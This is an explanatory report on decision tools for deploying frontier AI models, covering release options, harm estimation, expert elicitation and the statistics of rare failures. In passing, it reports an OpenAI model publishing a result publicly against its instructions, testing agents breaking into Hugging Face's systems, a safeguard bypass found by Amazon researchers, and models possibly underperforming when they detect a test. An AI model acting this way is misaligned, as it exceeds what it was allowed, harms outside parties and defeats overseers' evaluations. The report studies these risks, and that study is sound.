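# Decision tools for deploying frontier AI systems under imperfect information

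## The deployment decision and what is unknown about it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, whereas older AI products usually did a single job. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but the frontier moves so quickly that two years later all three were far behind it.

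Deploying a model means making it available to the developer's own staff, selected users or the public, or releasing it as files that anyone can download. When developers decide whether to deploy a new model, they do not know how likely it is to cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. The tools for such choices come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

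Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the danger from frontier AI could stem from a small number of deployment decisions. A company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, even if no one there has written that level down. They give the example of a release that raises the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%.

### Release options and how far a developer can reverse them

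A developer with a finished model has roughly five options. They differ in exposure, meaning how much the model is used and by whom, relative to full public release. They differ even more in what the developer can undo afterwards.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nobody, apart from testers in a closed environment | Nothing to take back; release stays possible |
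| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Access, at any time |
| Vetted users | Selected outside organisations | Access, at any time |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Anyone who signs up | Access, for all users at once |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who copies the files | Almost nothing |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

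Published scales of release have more levels than this table. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, has seven. It separates chat-only access from access that lets programmers build the model into their own software, and weights released alone from weights released with training code and data. For a decision about severe harm, though, the important distinction is between models that stay on a server and models whose weights can be downloaded.

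A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release. The American developer Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, suspended it for all users three days later after a government order, and restored it on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The developer can also give users different levels of access at the same time. Anthropic gave a small group of cyber-defence partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

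Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot shut the model off. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters many casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined people can still find copies stored elsewhere. The developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. The freedom to copy and modify the model also makes its release beneficial. Researchers who could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model can study one and adapt it, for example to a language that commercial products neglect, and they can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

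Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which one of the company's models published a result on a public website, although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own work. The published result was a harmless improvement in training small language models, but stolen passwords would have spread just as easily.

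The most closed options also carry risk. Thieves may steal the weights of a model that its developer has chosen not to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025, but that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Internal use also gets much less outside scrutiny than public release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that companies often give their most advanced systems to their own staff first, and that outsiders know little about how companies take that step.

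A developer can change its deployment decision over time. In staged deployment, it increases the system's exposure in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or withdraw. This requires the ability to shut off access, so it has to happen before the weights are released.

### Known odds, disputed odds and unlisted outcomes

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is. A probability of 0.05 is the same as 5%, or one chance in twenty. People can estimate the probability of a recurring event by counting how often it happens, but for an event that has never happened, the number is somebody's judgement. Much confusion about AI risk comes from treating these two kinds of number alike. Another difficulty is that nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

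Odds are known when the deciders can measure how often something happens and have good reason to expect the same frequency in future, as with dice. The safeguards on Fable 5 provide an AI example. Researchers at Amazon found a way of wording requests that got past them, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop it. Anthropic reports that the safeguards now block this technique in over 99% of cases, so fewer than 100 of 10,000 similar attempts should get through. The figure is useful because anyone with access can repeat the attempt thousands of times. It covers only that technique and doesn't predict how often an untried one would succeed.

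Disputed odds arise when people can name an event but cannot agree how likely it is. In the same episode, for example, the US government put export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon finding. Anthropic examined the finding and judged it minor, because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its tests were of a kind that others could check, and by its account government researchers agreed that the safeguards were very strong. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of such a bypass, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Some harms are even harder to assess. Researchers who try to estimate the chance that people lose control of an AI system have no relevant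 historical data, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so two careful experts can start from different assumptions and reach very different estimates.

Unlisted outcomes are events that nobody put on the list, so nobody can assign them a probability. The OpenAI model that published its result is an example. It was built to work alone for long periods, and during limited internal use it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. Being able to test for those failures is a real gain, but OpenAI found them by running the model, and finding them does not show how many other surprises remain.

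The same limit applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable and severe failures.

Decision theorists use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. A release usually involves some known probabilities as well, and it is tempting to use these in place of the ones nobody can measure.

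### Who decides, who gains and who bears the harm

The company makes the initial decision about whether to deploy a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches outside users. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

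Governments have a growing but unsettled part in the decision. In June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before public release. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that these promises are also voluntary, while a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

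However, government restrictions on deployment are not always voluntary. The export controls on Fable 5 were an order that took effect immediately. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer in 2026 therefore has to account for government decisions about deployment, whose criteria it may not know in advance.

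The gains from a release go first to the developer, as revenue and market position, and to its customers, who get a better tool, but much of the harm can fall on others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

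Koessler and colleagues separate societal risk, meaning harm to individuals, groups and society, from business risk, meaning financial, legal and reputational damage to the company. Lawsuits and lost customers turn some societal risk into business risk, but a company cannot lose more than it has, and a catastrophe can cost far more than any company is worth. A developer that counts only business risk will therefore find release more attractive than the public would. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much.

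### Expected value and the decision table

To compare options whose results are uncertain, an analyst needs some way to boil several possible outcomes down to one figure. The usual way is the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a bet wins 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 18 − 10 = 8.

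Someone who took the bet a thousand times would gain an average of about 8 per bet, although no single bet pays 8. A company releases a given model only once, and may not survive a bad result to try again. The expected value still summarises the prospects of such a choice, but it is debatable whether the company should decide by expected value alone.

A decision table lays out the problem. Each row is an option the decider can choose. Each column is a possible state of the world, and the decider neither controls nor knows which one holds. Each cell gives the payoff for that option in that state, a number for how good or bad the result is. The columns must cover every possibility without overlapping, which is hard to achieve when some outcomes are unlisted.

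### An invented release decision

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has a new model that has a severe flaw with probability p and is sound with probability 1 − p. The developer can hold the model, release it to the general public through its own servers, or release it in stages. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and count the benefits and harms to everyone affected, not only the developer.

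| Option | Model is sound (probability 1 − p) | Model has a severe flaw (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| General release | +10 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | +8 | −50 if the developer catches the flaw (probability 0.8); −1,050 if it does not (probability 0.2) |

General release gains 10 units if the model is sound and loses 1,000 if it is flawed. Staged release of a sound model gains only 8, because many users have to wait. Staged release of a flawed model loses 50 units during the stage itself. The developer then catches the flaw with probability 0.8 and withdraws the model, which prevents further loss. With probability 0.2, the developer misses the flaw and goes on to full release, which loses another 1,000.

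Those two possibilities combine into a single expected value for the staged release of a flawed model:

0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−1,050) = −40 − 210 = −250.

The figure of −250 is convenient for calculation, but the developer would in fact end up at −50 or at −1,050.

The experts whom the developer consults put p anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, a fiftyfold range. The odds are disputed, and the table contains no basis for deciding which expert to believe. The 0.8 is treated as known, but in a real release it would also be a disputed estimate.

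Setting the payoff of holding at 0 is the biggest simplification. Holding denies users the benefits of a sound model and leaves the market to competitors. A model can also do damage before any release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement made after that break-in, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The 0 is best read as a baseline for measuring the other payoffs.

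Using a single scale for payoffs also hides the differences between kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues include economic damage, physical harm, erosion of trust and violations of rights among the harms a frontier system may cause, and they doubt that there is an obvious way to add these together. They also warn that a numerical score can look more precise than it is. The −1,000 is an assumed value, and a real developer would have to defend the number it chose.

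Finally, the model in the example is either sound or severely flawed, whereas real flaws vary in severity and a model can have several at once. The table also has no column for a failure that nobody imagined. A developer could add a column labelled "something else", but would have to estimate its probability and payoffs with very little evidence.

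## Estimating the probability and size of harm

A test may show that a model can break into a simulated company network. Before a release, the developer needs to know how many real companies criminals would break into with its help, and what that would cost. To estimate this, an analyst describes a specific way harm could occur, splits it into parts and estimates each one. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used this method, but it is new to frontier AI, where it has so far produced estimates with very wide ranges.

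### From a capability to a scenario

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Pick a scenario, with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages an attempt must complete, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
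4. Choose a measurement of the model's ability, usually its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks.
5. Estimate how a model with that score would change each number.
6. Combine the numbers into an estimate of total harm.

The choice of scenarios limits what an estimate of harm can cover. The categories that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks combine in 560 ways, and an analyst can model only a few in detail. The researchers prefer to model attacks that have been common in the past, but acknowledge that this could miss new kinds, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars. Analysts must also judge how finely to split each scenario. Small parts are easier to estimate, but real attackers may take a route that the analysis leaves out.

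Even the baseline takes a good deal of guesswork. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They estimated how many criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against medium-sized firms in one particular way. They started from roughly 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger gangs, and assumed that about 200 were the right size. They then kept the 40% that attack medium-sized firms, the 40% of those that steal data as well as locking it, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws, which left about ten groups. They admit that their sources were unclear about the share that both steal and lock data.

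Their plausible ranges are 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group a year. Multiplying the low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is already wide before anyone estimates the effect of AI.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what would exist without it. Other capable models are already available, so a baseline without any AI may be the wrong comparison. However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* against comparing new models only with earlier ones. Each increase then looks small, and people gradually accept a level of risk they would once have rejected. A careful analyst therefore reports the risk relative to both existing models and a baseline without AI.

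### The expected-harm formula

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this formula once with AI and once without, and subtract:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm when it does. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 marks the baseline. They add up the results for all kinds of attack, and then multiply by a factor s for the form of release:

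added harm under a given release = s × added harm under public access.

The value of s is 1 for public access through the developer's servers. It is below 1 when fewer attackers can reach the model, and it can exceed 1 for downloadable weights because users can remove the safeguards.

The calculation covers ten kinds of attack and a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026. Take ransomware attacks on large organisations. The baseline has 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. Anterola and colleagues assume that the model leads to 10% more attempts and that the extra ones succeed with probability 0.60:

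5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 0.60 success rate comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. With only ten runs, the true rate could be quite different. The calculation also includes only the extra attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 0.50 to 0.60, there would be another 5,000 successes and another $20 billion of harm.

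Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the ten baselines add up to about $500 billion a year, combining surveys of British businesses and American individuals with worldwide spending on security. They think there is a 90% chance that the true value is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

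| Form of release | Factor s | Added harm per year, baseline of $500 billion | Added harm per year, baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
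| Internal use | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The last column understates the uncertainty in the estimates because it varies only the baseline. Anterola and colleagues say that the other inputs are their own priors, meaning judgements they made without data specific to the question. They chose the ten baseline rows to total $500 billion. About 73% of the added harm under public access comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. That share follows from how Anterola and colleagues divided the total, and they do not present it as a finding.

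The values of s are the weakest numbers for a developer choosing between forms of release. Moving from public access to vetted users cuts the estimate about 200-fold, and all of that reduction comes from guesses about how well identity checks and monitoring keep attackers out. Anterola and colleagues describe these values as targets for auditors to check.

The calculation also leaves out the use of AI for defence. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added low-skill crime, the figure for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If they cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That seems reasonable, since the claim would fail only if the central estimate were 68 times too high. They advise against using the individual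 figures in a release decision until someone has validated them independently.

### Why biology has no comparable number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before producing a numerical estimate. In cybersecurity, an analyst can check the number of attempts, the success rate and the losses against records of real crime. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for this. There are close to zero attempts per year, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts could still estimate all three terms, but nobody could check their estimates against historical data.

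Experiments on how much models help people have not produced reliable probabilities for each stage of an attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation reported in 2024 that they found no statistically significant difference in workability between attack plans from teams using a language model and those from teams with only the internet. Their experiment scored whole plans, so it gives no probability for any single stage. In Anthropic's trials, people's written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. But these trials had small samples and no reported margins of error, and a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested, so the apparent decline may not be real.

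When an attacker must complete several stages, the probability of success is the product of the stage probabilities, each conditional on success in the earlier stages. This product cannot exceed its smallest factor, which is somewhat reassuring. If a group would fail at the laboratory work 99 times in 100, perfect written advice cannot raise its overall chance of success above 1%.

This reassurance is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, some stages can be completed in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, almost double. Second, Anterola and colleagues point out that AI design tools and automated laboratories are already making the practical stages easier, so an estimate that treats laboratory skill as a fixed barrier will go out of date.

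### Structured expert elicitation

When data are missing, estimates have to come from experts. Structured expert elicitation is designed to keep one confident expert from deciding the result and to record how uncertain each expert is. Murray and colleagues use a version in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them alone. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

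The questions link test scores to real-world outcomes. An expert might be asked to assume that a certain hacking task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimate how many criminal groups would attempt ransomware attacks if they had that model. Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists for their cyber study, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone.

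A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers. Each of many runs picked an expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and calculated the total harm. Using one expert per run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about the rest. Mixing experts within a run would average out those differences and make the result look too certain.

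The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a number of attacks has no upper limit. Some experts whose guesses lay far from the group average gave suitably wide uncertainty ranges, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average. One expert's estimate for the world with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

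Murray and colleagues' nine experts could not cover all nine scenarios, so they assessed only the one on ransomware. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from a language model playing five invented specialists. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, where its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human and simulated estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

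In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two it appeared to lower it, but this is partly an artefact. The baseline ranges in those two scenarios stretched far upwards, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ranges, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For example, a developer who took the espionage result literally would conclude that AI makes state spying less harmful.

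Rare disasters also make the average harm hard to estimate. Suppose 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $5 billion. The average is about $6 million, but someone who has seen only ordinary attacks would estimate $1 million. Experts find such extremes hard to judge, and Murray and colleagues think their method probably understates the total where a few huge losses dominate. They recommend modelling the extremes separately.

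### Bayesian networks

The inputs to a risk estimate usually depend on one another. For example, better defences make attacks less likely to succeed, which may discourage criminals from trying. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependencies that can be used to calculate probabilities. Each node is a variable with a list of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Jackson and colleagues propose using these networks to judge how close an AI model is to an unacceptable level of risk, and sketch one for phishing.

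A three-node network with invented numbers illustrates the method. The first node is whether a new model writes highly convincing phishing messages (probability 0.4), and the second is whether email filters keep up (probability 0.7). Arrows run from both to the third node, whether successful phishing rises sharply within a year. The analyst must supply a probability of a sharp rise for each of the four combinations of outcomes at the first two nodes.

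| Convincing messages | Filters keep up | Probability of this combination | Probability of a sharp rise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| No | No | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.054 |

The products add up to 0.227, so the chance of a sharp rise is about 23%. If the developer learns that the filters are failing, only the second and fourth rows remain possible, and the chance becomes (0.096 + 0.054) ÷ 0.30 = 0.50.

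The network also works backwards from an effect to its causes. Suppose phishing does rise sharply. The two rows with convincing messages account for 0.056 + 0.096 = 0.152 of the total of 0.227, so the probability that the model writes convincing messages goes up from 0.40 to 0.152 ÷ 0.227, or about 0.67. The probability that the filters are failing goes up from 0.30 to about 0.66. An analyst can also change one input at a time to see which affects the result most and so deserves more research.

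The arithmetic is sound, but every result depends on the probabilities and arrows that analysts chose. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell products. Criminals also change their methods, so analysts have to keep revising both the diagram and its numbers. The network in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues treats each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure. It also has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

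### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

All of these methods give the probability of harm on the assumption that the analysis is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that for very small risks this assumption can matter more than the answer. They were writing about safety arguments for particle colliders, but the reasoning is general. The full probability of harm is

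P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. It has a 1% chance of being flawed, and in that case the risk is one in a thousand. Then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.000011.

The total probability of harm is about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the 1% chance that the argument is flawed. If a new argument supported an estimate of one in ten million but had the same 1% chance of error, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Checking the original argument until the chance of a flaw fell to 0.1% would lower the total to about 2 in a million. When the estimated risk is tiny, it is therefore usually better to check the reasoning than to refine the estimate.

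The 1% and the one in a thousand are themselves judgements that critics may fairly question. Analysts can get some idea of how reliable such estimates are by estimating the same quantity in two ways. Anterola and colleagues did this for an attack on a corporate network. Simulating the attack gave a success probability of 0.60, while multiplying separate estimates for each stage gave 0.084, about one-seventh as high. Neither calculation contains an arithmetic error. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated added harm from attacks on large organisations from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the difference, and a developer should treat a gap of that size as normal for this field.

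Doubt about whether an expert's reasoning is right changes low estimates proportionally much more than high ones. In the hypothetical release decision, the most optimistic expert puts the probability of a severe flaw at 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that this expert's reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 5%, the estimate rises almost sixfold, to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. The most pessimistic expert's estimate is 5%. If there is a 10% chance that 0.1% is right instead, that estimate falls only to about 4.5%.

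### What an honest estimate contains

An honest estimate gives a range, the source of each input, and the evidence that would change it. In the cyber calculation, for example, public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add tens of billions of dollars a year to the cost of cybercrime. Uncertainty about the baseline alone produces a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Uncertainty about the other inputs widens that range, but nobody has calculated by how much. The baseline comes from surveys and security spending, the success rate for attacks on large organisations comes from ten simulated runs, and most of the other inputs come from the authors' judgement. Evidence that defenders gain as much from AI as petty criminals do could more than halve the estimate.

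Decision-makers may also want the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount, as Murray and colleagues suggest, because an average can hide a small chance of catastrophe. The estimate should also be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. Almost any outcome is consistent with a forecast of "significantly" more damage, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly losses barely move, its developers have to explain why.

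Breaking an estimate into parts also shows what a disagreement is about. In the hypothetical release decision, the developer learns little from the experts' figures of 0.1% and 5% alone. If the experts disagree about how well the safeguards work, the developer can test them, but further tests may do little to resolve a disagreement about failures that nobody has yet imagined.

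## What test results show about rare failures

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests on a model before release and sees no severe failures. This rules out frequent failures, but the model could still fail often enough to cause enormous harm once millions of people use it.

### The rule of three

Let q be the probability that the model fails on a single use. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The higher q is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any value of q that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out solves

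(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so nq ≈ 3 and

q ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the failure rate at 95% confidence. A model that failed at that rate would fail a million times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show it. The developer would need three billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses.

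*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence attached to this bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

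The invented release decision shows the difference. There, p is the probability that the model has a severe flaw, and the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%. Suppose a sound model always passes and a flawed one passes all 3,000 tests with probability c. After a clean run, Bayes' rule changes p to

pc ÷ (pc + 1 − p).

| A flawed model fails once in | Chance c that it passes 3,000 tests | An estimate of 5% becomes | An estimate of 0.1% becomes |
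|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 5% | 0.26% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 uses | 74% | 3.8% | 0.074% |
| 1,000,000 uses | 99.7% | 4.99% | 0.0997% |

If the flaw shows up once in a million uses, the developer learns almost nothing from the tests. The two experts' estimates also stay about fifty times apart in every row, because the same clean run lowers both by nearly the same factor.

### Classic limits on reliability testing

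Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for flight-control computers is a failure probability of about one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long NASA would have to test such a system to expect one failure. One copy would have to run for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

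Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to under 0.1% per input as testers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would have met the aviation standard after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs are ones that rarely cause failures.

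Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior view should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If the test is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. If we count uses instead of hours, 3,000 uses without a failure give a chance of about three in a million that the next billion will also be free of failures. An observer who has good reasons from outside the test to trust the system can expect more. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, allows for such reasons when they are incomplete.

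These results rest on assumptions that favour the tester. Butler and Finelli assume that the failure probability stays constant, that inputs are independent, and that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Littlewood and Strigini add that the tests must resemble real use. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a failure-free record strictly applies only to the version tested. AI developers often retrain a model or adjust its safeguards late in testing, and should be cautious about applying earlier results to the changed system.

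These calculations require years of testing because the systems run in real time. Butler and Finelli note that a system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A chatbot is closer to that case than an aircraft is, since a developer can run thousands of queries at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they thought that very long tests shift the doubt to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the checker recognises failures. For example, if an automated checker misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound of only 0.2% on the failure rate.

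### Forecasts from small tests to large deployments

A pass-or-fail test throws away useful information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may bring a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both pass a test although one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other of one in a billion. Their method uses that difference to forecast what will happen with many more queries:

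1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability P of each one, by sampling many answers or by calculating how probable a particular harmful answer is.
3. Convert each P into a score, −log(−log P), which rises with P.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
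5. Extend the line to a share of one in n. The score at that point gives the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics on the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Some misses must have been very large, since the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.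 A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 queries. That chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

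Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which misses the same advice in other words. Sampling answers avoids this but takes much more computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

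To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, they deliberately make an unsafe copy of the model:

1. Alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more likely.
2. Use some of the questions to choose the strength of the change that gives the steadiest estimates.
3. Sample answers from the unsafe copy, and have another AI model judge which are harmful.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, and average over all the answers.

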